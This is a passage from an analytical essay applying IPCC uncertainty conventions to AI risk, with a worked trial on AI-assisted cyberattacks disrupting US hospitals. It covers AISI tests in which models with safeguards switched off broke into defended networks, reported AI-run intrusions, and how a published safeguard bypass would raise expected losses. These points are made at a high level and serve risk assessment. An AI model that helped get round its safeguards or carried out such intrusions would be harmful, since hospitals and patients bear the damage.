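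Experts in a field tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The tournament's experts also forecast AI benchmarks more accurately, but that may not make their higher estimates of catastrophe more reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether short-run accuracy was correlated with views of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The test used 38 questions, many of them not about AI, so it could have missed a real link. There is still good reason to doubt a link, because a benchmark forecast concerns only a model's capability, while a catastrophe also depends on who uses the model, what it can access and how people respond.

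Wrong forecasts of AI capabilities can still make a risk estimate out of date. AI scored about 40% on FrontierMath soon after the Delphi experts gave their last answers, and less than a year later it scored 94%. An expert who had assumed slower progress might now give a higher probability of catastrophe, or a lower one because the better models had done less damage than expected. A report should therefore state when the experts made their estimates, as well as when it was published.

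### Who answers, and what an average hides

Recruitment can shift a survey's results. The Delphi researchers invited 826 people through their own database and colleagues' recommendations, and 163 completed the survey. Others joined through routes that included a public form. About 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and those who rated a particular risk had often chosen to study it.

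*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read them. A panel of safety specialists would give higher estimates of the risk in either case, but only the first explanation is a reason to prefer those estimates.

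The choice of panel also affects forecasts that can be checked. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI reported expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes another panel, known as LEAP, whose 339 experts, chosen from several fields, make forecasts every month. Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was higher than most of the LEAP forecasts. LEAP's members seem qualified, but their answers on this question were much further from the result than those of the survey respondents.

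Averaging experts' estimates can hide disagreement, whether in a survey or behind an IPCC rating, and taking the median can hide even more. If 80 of 100 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and the other 20 put it at 85%, the mean is 21%, but the median is 5%, the same as if all 100 had answered 5%.

The Delphi study's mean estimate for weapons and cyberattacks is 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.1–27.5%. The interval shows how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, or give a likely range for the true risk. But *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophic outcomes. In their comments on AI that pursues its own goals, some called the danger implausible with current designs, while others thought it might be "rapidly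 catastrophic". The data are public, so other researchers can check whether the answers fall into distinct groups.

Grouping experts by profession may not separate those who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers in LEAP. Assessors would do better to publish the whole distribution of answers than to guess in advance which groups will disagree.

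### Which findings could carry a likelihood term

The IPCC lets authors base probabilities on expert judgement, but normally only where they have high confidence in it. Applied to AI, that standard would allow likelihood terms for some findings and not for others:

| Finding | Available record | What an assessor could report |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score or a company's revenue in a year's time | Many checked forecasts, often too low | A likelihood term, with more room for fast progress than experts first suggest |
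| AI's effect on employment or GDP over the next few years | Few checked forecasts, with no large error so far | A likelihood term with medium confidence |
| Yearly losses from a common harm, such as fraud | Past losses, where someone has counted them reliably | A likelihood term for losses above a stated amount |
| Which groups and sectors are most vulnerable | Expert ratings, with most agreement at the top of the scale | A confidence rating |
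| Whether mitigations would reduce a risk | Experts expected lower severity for all 24 risks | A confidence rating for the direction only |
| An unprecedented catastrophe | Almost nothing to check | A low confidence rating, or the terms for evidence and agreement |

The second row stretches the IPCC's rule in the way AR6 did, by pairing a probability with medium confidence.

The last row will disappoint a minister who has to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. The minister could also take low confidence as a reason to do nothing, although it describes the evidence and not the size of the danger. An assessor can help by publishing the experts' answers as survey results, including how many gave less than 1% and how many gave more than 20%. Using a likelihood term instead would present the experts' average as the assessor's own finding. It would also sound too reassuring, since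 21% falls under "unlikely", a word that prompts many people to think of reasons an event won't happen.

Assessors can also forecast some of the steps that would have to precede a catastrophe, such as whether any model will pass a stated score on a hacking test by next June. A company that published such forecasts regularly would build its own track record, which outsiders could check by counting how many of the forecast outcomes happened. Of 50 outcomes the company had called "likely", at least about 33 should have happened.

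## A worked trial on AI-enabled cyberattacks

This section tries all three IPCC conventions together on one question: what is the risk that AI-assisted cyberattacks will disrupt essential services, such as hospitals, in 2027? The findings, ratings and diagram below are the author's illustration, not an official assessment.

The question needs more precise wording before anyone can rate an answer. "Essential services" includes water and electricity, but the trial covers only US hospitals, because a public count of disruptions exists for them. An attack counts if its effects on patient care became public. "AI-assisted" could describe anything from a criminal who corrects an email with a chatbot to an AI agent that carries out a whole intrusion. Here it means AI made the attack possible or much cheaper.

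Investigators often can't establish that. In November 2026 a suspected ransomware attack forced the University Hospital of Guadeloupe to postpone surgery and suspend some cancer treatments, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*. France's cybersecurity agency was examining whether the attackers had come in through an IT supplier. It was unclear who they were or whether they had used AI.

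### Figures for each determinant

The evidence on the hazard changed quickly during 2026. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI then built harder test networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest of these in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt. The hardest network had stronger security controls than the April one, and its designers had not planted a way in.

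AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result shows what the models can do, but not what an ordinary customer can get them to do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus". The statement adds authority but little independent evidence, because NCSC had advised AISI on the test networks.

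Another government test measured a hazard precisely without measuring risk. In July, AISI and its US counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives success rates, with 95% confidence intervals, on a benchmark for turning a known flaw into a working attack. The intervals describe uncertainty about the score, not about how many hospitals have such flaws or how many criminals would use the model.

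Some AI-run attacks have also happened outside the laboratory. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026, and reported attacks on several government organisations in an Asian country that August. None of these examples is an attack on a hospital. Booz Allen also has a reason to stress the danger, because it sells cybersecurity services.

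*Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (Van Alstin, 2026) summarises the Health Management Academy's count of the harm itself. The academy counted 11 attacks that disrupted patient care in 2022, 21 in 2023, 13 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 8 in 2026 by the end of September. The count leaves out attacks on suppliers and any disruption that never became public, and it doesn't record whether the attackers used AI.

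| Determinant | Public figures | What the trial lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Two models solved AISI's hardest test network in every completed run | How many criminals can use such models without safeguards |
| Exposure | 21 of the 65 attacks hit two or more hospitals, and the largest affected about 140 | The number of hospital systems that attackers can reach from the internet |
| Vulnerability | 58 of the 65 attacks forced staff to use paper, and 26 diverted ambulances | How long hospitals take to install fixes, and how many have working backups |
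| Response | The NCSC has advised organisations to reduce their exposure and install fixes within hours | How many hospitals follow such advice or use AI to defend themselves |

The advice in the last row comes from KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Advice is weak evidence of a response, since a hospital may not have the staff to follow it.

The vulnerability figures also cover only attacks that disrupted care, so they don't show how many hospitals withstood an attack because their backups worked. The 58 could include hospitals with strong defences as well as weak ones. Van Alstin also reports that health organisations notified federal regulators of 776 data breaches in 2025, the third annual rise in a row, while the number of disruptive attacks fell. Hospitals may be getting better at keeping services running, but the two trends may have little to do with each other,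 because the breaches cover more kinds of organisation and include incidents that were never likely to interrupt care.

### Three findings

The ratings follow the IPCC's 2010 rules:

| Finding for US hospitals in 2027 | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cyberattacks of any kind will publicly disrupt patient care at least five times | Medium | High | High | Very likely (90–100%) |
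| 2. AI will cause more disruptive attacks than there would be without it | Medium | Medium | Medium | None |
| 3. An attack run largely by AI will disrupt more than 100 hospitals at once | Limited | Low | None | None |

**Finding 1** is based on a record of past attacks, which shows eight in nine months, or about 10.7 a year. If attacks arrive independently at that rate, the chance of at least five in a year is about 98%. If the rate fell by a quarter, to eight a year, the chance would be about 90%. The evidence is only medium because it comes from one organisation's search of news coverage and hospital statements. But any attacks the search missed would mean the true rate was higher, which would strengthen the finding, and every full year in the record had at least 11. These two points justify high confidence, and therefore the use of a likelihood term.

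The finding is not about AI, though, and putting "AI-assisted" in front of "cyberattacks" would remove the basis for the number. Suppose there are ten disruptive attacks a year and AI plays an essential part in a share q of them. The chance of at least one AI-assisted disruption is then:

1 − e^(−10q)

| Share of attacks that depend on AI | Chance of at least one in the year | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
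| 1% | 10% | Very unlikely |
| 5% | 39% | About as likely as not |
| 10% | 63% | About as likely as not |
| 25% | 92% | Very likely |

None of the figures above gives q, so an assessor who wrote "very likely" would be reporting a guess that AI is essential to about a quarter of attacks. Hospitals and investigators could make this estimate much better by recording whether they found signs of AI, but the count does not yet include this information.

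**Finding 2** gives a direction but not an amount. The test results and the reported intrusions support it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) also supports it, using risk models to estimate that AI already increased expected losses in seven of nine attack scenarios. However, publicly reported disruptions at hospitals have not risen as models improved. Defenders also use AI, and nobody knows whether they or attackers will gain more from it in 2027.

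Medium evidence with medium agreement falls in the centre of the IPCC's grid, where the guidance gives no explicit rule. "Medium confidence" seems reasonable, but another assessor could defend "low". Counting attacks at the end of 2027 will not verify the finding, because no one can observe the same year without AI.

**Finding 3** describes the outcome that would worry a minister most. The only attack of that size in the record is the ransomware attack of May 2024, which took electronic health records offline at about 140 hospitals. One event in four and three-quarter years suggests a yearly chance of around 19% for an attack of that size by any means. But one event is weak evidence of the underlying rate, so the 95% interval is wide. It runs from one event in about 190 years to slightly more than one a year, or a yearly chance of between 0.5% and 69%. That range overlaps five of the IPCC's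 seven standard likelihood terms, and it doesn't yet account for how much of the attack AI would run.

The Delphi study of 24 AI risks found that experts also disagree sharply about extreme outcomes. The IPCC's rules therefore allow only a rating of "limited evidence, low agreement". An assessor should also list the conditions that would have to be met first, so that others can watch for them. Criminals would need a highly capable model without working safeguards, many hospitals would have to depend on the same system, and their backups would have to fail together. AISI's result shows that models with the required skill may already exist, but it isn't evidence about the other two conditions.

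### Rewriting a typical sentence

A report without these conventions might contain the sentence on the left. The version on the right uses the three findings.

| Unqualified sentence | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| "Frontier AI poses a serious and growing cyber risk to hospitals." | "There is a 90–100% probability that cyberattacks will disrupt care at US hospitals at least five times in 2027, with or without AI. We have medium confidence that AI will make such attacks more common than they would otherwise be, because the best models can now break into well-defended test networks when their safeguards are off. We can't give a probability for an AI-run attack on more than 100 hospitals at once. There is little evidence, and experts disagree. We also don't know how quickly most hospitals install security fixes." |

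The rewrite is about eight times as long, which is a drawback in a summary, but a hospital manager can act on it. Its last sentence identifies something the manager could check at their own hospital that week, while "serious and growing" suggests only that they should worry. Each claim also has its own rating, so a journalist can't easily attach the 90% to the attack on 100 hospitals.

An assessor with room for only one sentence should probably choose the one about AI making attacks more common, because that is what readers asked about. The first sentence has the best evidence, but on its own it would give readers a precise number about something else.

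### Looking for something to replace temperature

An ember needs a scale for whatever drives the risk. For AI, the scale could be the amount of computing used to train a model, an index of the model's general capability, or the length of the tasks it can complete.

Training compute is an attractive measure because developers can calculate it before they run any tests. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably fewer, according to quotations in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

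Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If an ember turned red at 10²⁶ operations in 2026, it would have to turn red at about 3 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and 10²⁵ in 2028. Authors would have to redraw it every year, even if the capability remained just as dangerous. A policymaker who kept the 2026 version would think small training runs were safe. BackslashN raises a similar concern about international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters.

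Compute still has some use as an indicator despite Kaplan's statement, which covers only "most" Claude models. The strongest may have used more compute, and Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Compute can help show who is able to build a frontier model, but it is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do.

Kaplan was replying to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike compute, pretraining loss reflects improvements in algorithms. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

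But loss doesn't capture the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On an ember with loss as its axis, the two would sit at roughly the same height. OpenAI also measured loss on its own private code, so other companies can't place their models on the same scale.

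A capability index covers both stages. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, which lets Epoch AI compare models from years when no single benchmark was informative. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, if a transition zone on an ember were ten points wide, the best models would cross it in less than nine months. Global warming takes decades to cross a zone one degree wide, which gives the IPCC time to assess it and governments time to respond.

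The index also mixes skills that matter for cyberattacks with others that don't, so two models could have the same score even if only one is good at breaking into networks. A rise from 140 to 150 may not add the same amount of ability as a rise from 150 to 160. An ember is still valid with uneven steps, because only the order of the scores has to be right, but readers will probably treat a long yellow stretch as a long period of safety.

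Task length is the easiest of the three to picture, since a minister can understand "a task that takes an expert two days". Evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks and report the longest ones that an AI agent usually completes. But Murray and colleagues, who ranked the tasks in a hacking benchmark by the fastest human team's time, warn that some tasks take long because they are tedious rather than hard. An AI agent can easily persist through tedious work, so length can overstate the difficulty of such tasks. A short task that needs one unusual insight may also be more dangerous than a long routine one.

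For this risk, AISI's test networks suggest rating the best models by how well defended a network they can break into. This scale is better than any of the three because it measures the relevant skill and ranks results in an order readers can understand. Its main weakness is that models have already reached the top. AISI would have to keep building harder networks, and keep the old ones so that results remained comparable.

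### Drawing the ember

The levels need definitions before anyone can place them. In this illustration, white means that investigators have traced no disruption of US hospitals to AI. Yellow means that they trace at least one disruption a year to AI, with at least medium confidence. Red means that AI at least doubles the number of disruptions from the 2022–25 average of about 14 a year. Purple means that hospitals in several regions lose essential services for weeks at a time.

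The two bars represent weak and strong hospital defences. A hospital with weak defences leaves known flaws unfixed for months and has never tested its backups. One with strong defences fixes urgent flaws within days, exposes few systems to the internet and has practised restoring its records. Each bar is based on the assumptions that criminals can use the best models without safeguards and that all US hospitals have that bar's level of defence.

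| Hardest network that AI can break into | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| None of AISI's test networks | White | White |
| A small, weakly defended one (reported in April 2026) | White to yellow | White |
| A better-defended one with no planted weakness (reported in December 2026) | Yellow to red | White to yellow |
| One harder than any AISI has reported | Red to purple | Yellow to red |

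All of these placements deserve low confidence. One person chose them, without the anonymous rounds of judgement that the IPCC used for its recent embers, and an expert panel might move any of them by a whole level.

The table also conflicts with the Health Management Academy's count. Models reached the third row by December 2026, so hospitals with weak defences should be somewhere between yellow and red, but the count shows no increase. Part of the reason may be that the count stops in September. The bar may also be white because investigators didn't look for AI's role. The most likely reason is probably the assumption about access, since AISI had the models with their safeguards off and most criminals presumably did not.

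The comparison with temperature fails here because restricting access can limit the harm from a model's capability, but it cannot protect a town from the heat at 2°C of warming. A model's capability harms a hospital only if a would-be attacker can use the model, can afford to run it, and can get past its safeguards. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, make the general point that risk is not a property of a model alone and can change when its deployment does.

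A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Murray and colleagues estimate yearly losses by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. Suppose that 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, that 10% succeed, and that each success costs $10 million. The expected loss is $100 million. A new model attracts ten more groups and raises the success rate to 15%:

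30 × 5 × 0.15 × $10 million = $225 million

If safeguards prevent four-fifths of that increase, the expected loss is $125 million. If someone publishes a way to bypass them, the expected loss returns to $225 million the same week, although the model's capabilities have not changed. The same could happen if another developer released an equally capable model for anyone to download. An ember diagram with capability as its axis would not show the increase in risk in either case.

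Separate bars for weak and strong defences help a hospital see which bar describes it and what it would gain from stronger defences. They also help a government see why some hospitals worry more than others about the same model. But each bar describes a country where every hospital has the same defences. Where defences differ, attackers will prefer the weakly defended hospitals, so averaging the two bars would understate the danger to those hospitals.

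An assessor who also wanted to show access would need four bars, one for each combination of weak or strong defences with working or bypassed safeguards. Separating hospitals that share a supplier from those that don't would make eight. At that point a dated table would probably be easier to read than a diagram. It could also show the assumptions beside each rating, whereas an ember diagram usually puts them in a caption.

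### What risk models can add

The IPCC conventions could not have produced the $225 million estimate or any other in this trial. Finding 1 needed a count and a simple probability model, and finding 3 had no likelihood because there was neither a long record nor a trustworthy model. Several groups are trying to build such models for AI.

The oldest approach is probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent in the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power. Engineers identify sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to harms that spread through society. Assessors trace pathways from a system's capabilities to harm and record their evidence and assumptions with each estimate, much as IPCC authors do in a traceable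 account.

Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating the probability of unprecedented events in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of as exact figures. Such bands would suit finding 3 better than the IPCC's likelihood scale, whose lowest term covers everything up to 1%. But AI assessors lack the long records that let nuclear engineers estimate how often a valve fails, and a capable agent may find a route to its goal that nobody had anticipated.

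Scenario-based work starts by mapping the steps from hazard to harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, does this for six kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, and treats a model's capability as the hazard, as the trial above does. Such a map can show where a safeguard might interrupt an attack, but not how probable the attack is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* argues that assessors need both scenarios and estimates, because a scenario alone can't support a decision that weighs costs against benefits. It also describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which is a fair criticism of any ember that uses them as its only axis.

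Murray and colleagues combine the two for nine kinds of cyberattack. They divide each attack into the steps that must all succeed, then multiply the chances of each step succeeding given the one before, so small improvements across the steps can greatly change the result. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. If AI raises every step to 80%, the attack succeeds about 33% of the time. If defenders then cut one step to 10%, the attack succeeds about 4% of the time, less than before AI improved any step. A capability test that covered only the other four steps would not detect this drop.

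The researchers asked cybersecurity experts to estimate how each number would change if an AI model could solve particular benchmark tasks. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part in two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. A computer then drew thousands of values from the experts' ranges and combined them into a distribution of yearly losses. Each draw used one expert's answers for every step, so an expert who was pessimistic about one step stayed pessimistic about the others.

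This took so much work that the nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, the researchers had an AI model play five imaginary experts. Where the researchers could compare the two groups, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk than the AI estimators did, sometimes more than ten times as large. In two of the nine scenarios, the AI estimators' answers implied that AI reduced the risk, partly because their ranges for attacks with AI were narrower than those for attacks without it. Murray and colleagues sensibly advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

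The models also leave out factors that the IPCC's determinants of risk (hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response) would have prompted an assessor to include. They don't model how defenders might respond, because the researchers expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI, although the researchers suggest adding a factor for safeguards later. They also measure harm in dollars, so a postponed cancer operation counts only for its financial cost.

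The IPCC's format could report such results well. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer the probability that losses exceed a stated amount to a single expected loss. If 80% of the simulated losses for one scenario exceeded $1 billion, an assessor with high confidence in the model could write that losses above $1 billion were "likely (66–100%)". But the human and AI estimates differ too much for anyone to have high confidence, so the assessor should publish both sets of results and rate the agreement as low.

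These estimates are also out of date. They reflect AI systems of October 2025, when the best scores on the two benchmarks were 55% and 12.5%, and AISI's results suggest that models have improved a great deal since then. Murray and colleagues also estimated the risk from a model that could solve every task. If they showed their nine experts AISI's results and asked them again, this time about attacks on hospitals, the answers could provide a range for finding 2, which now gives only a direction.
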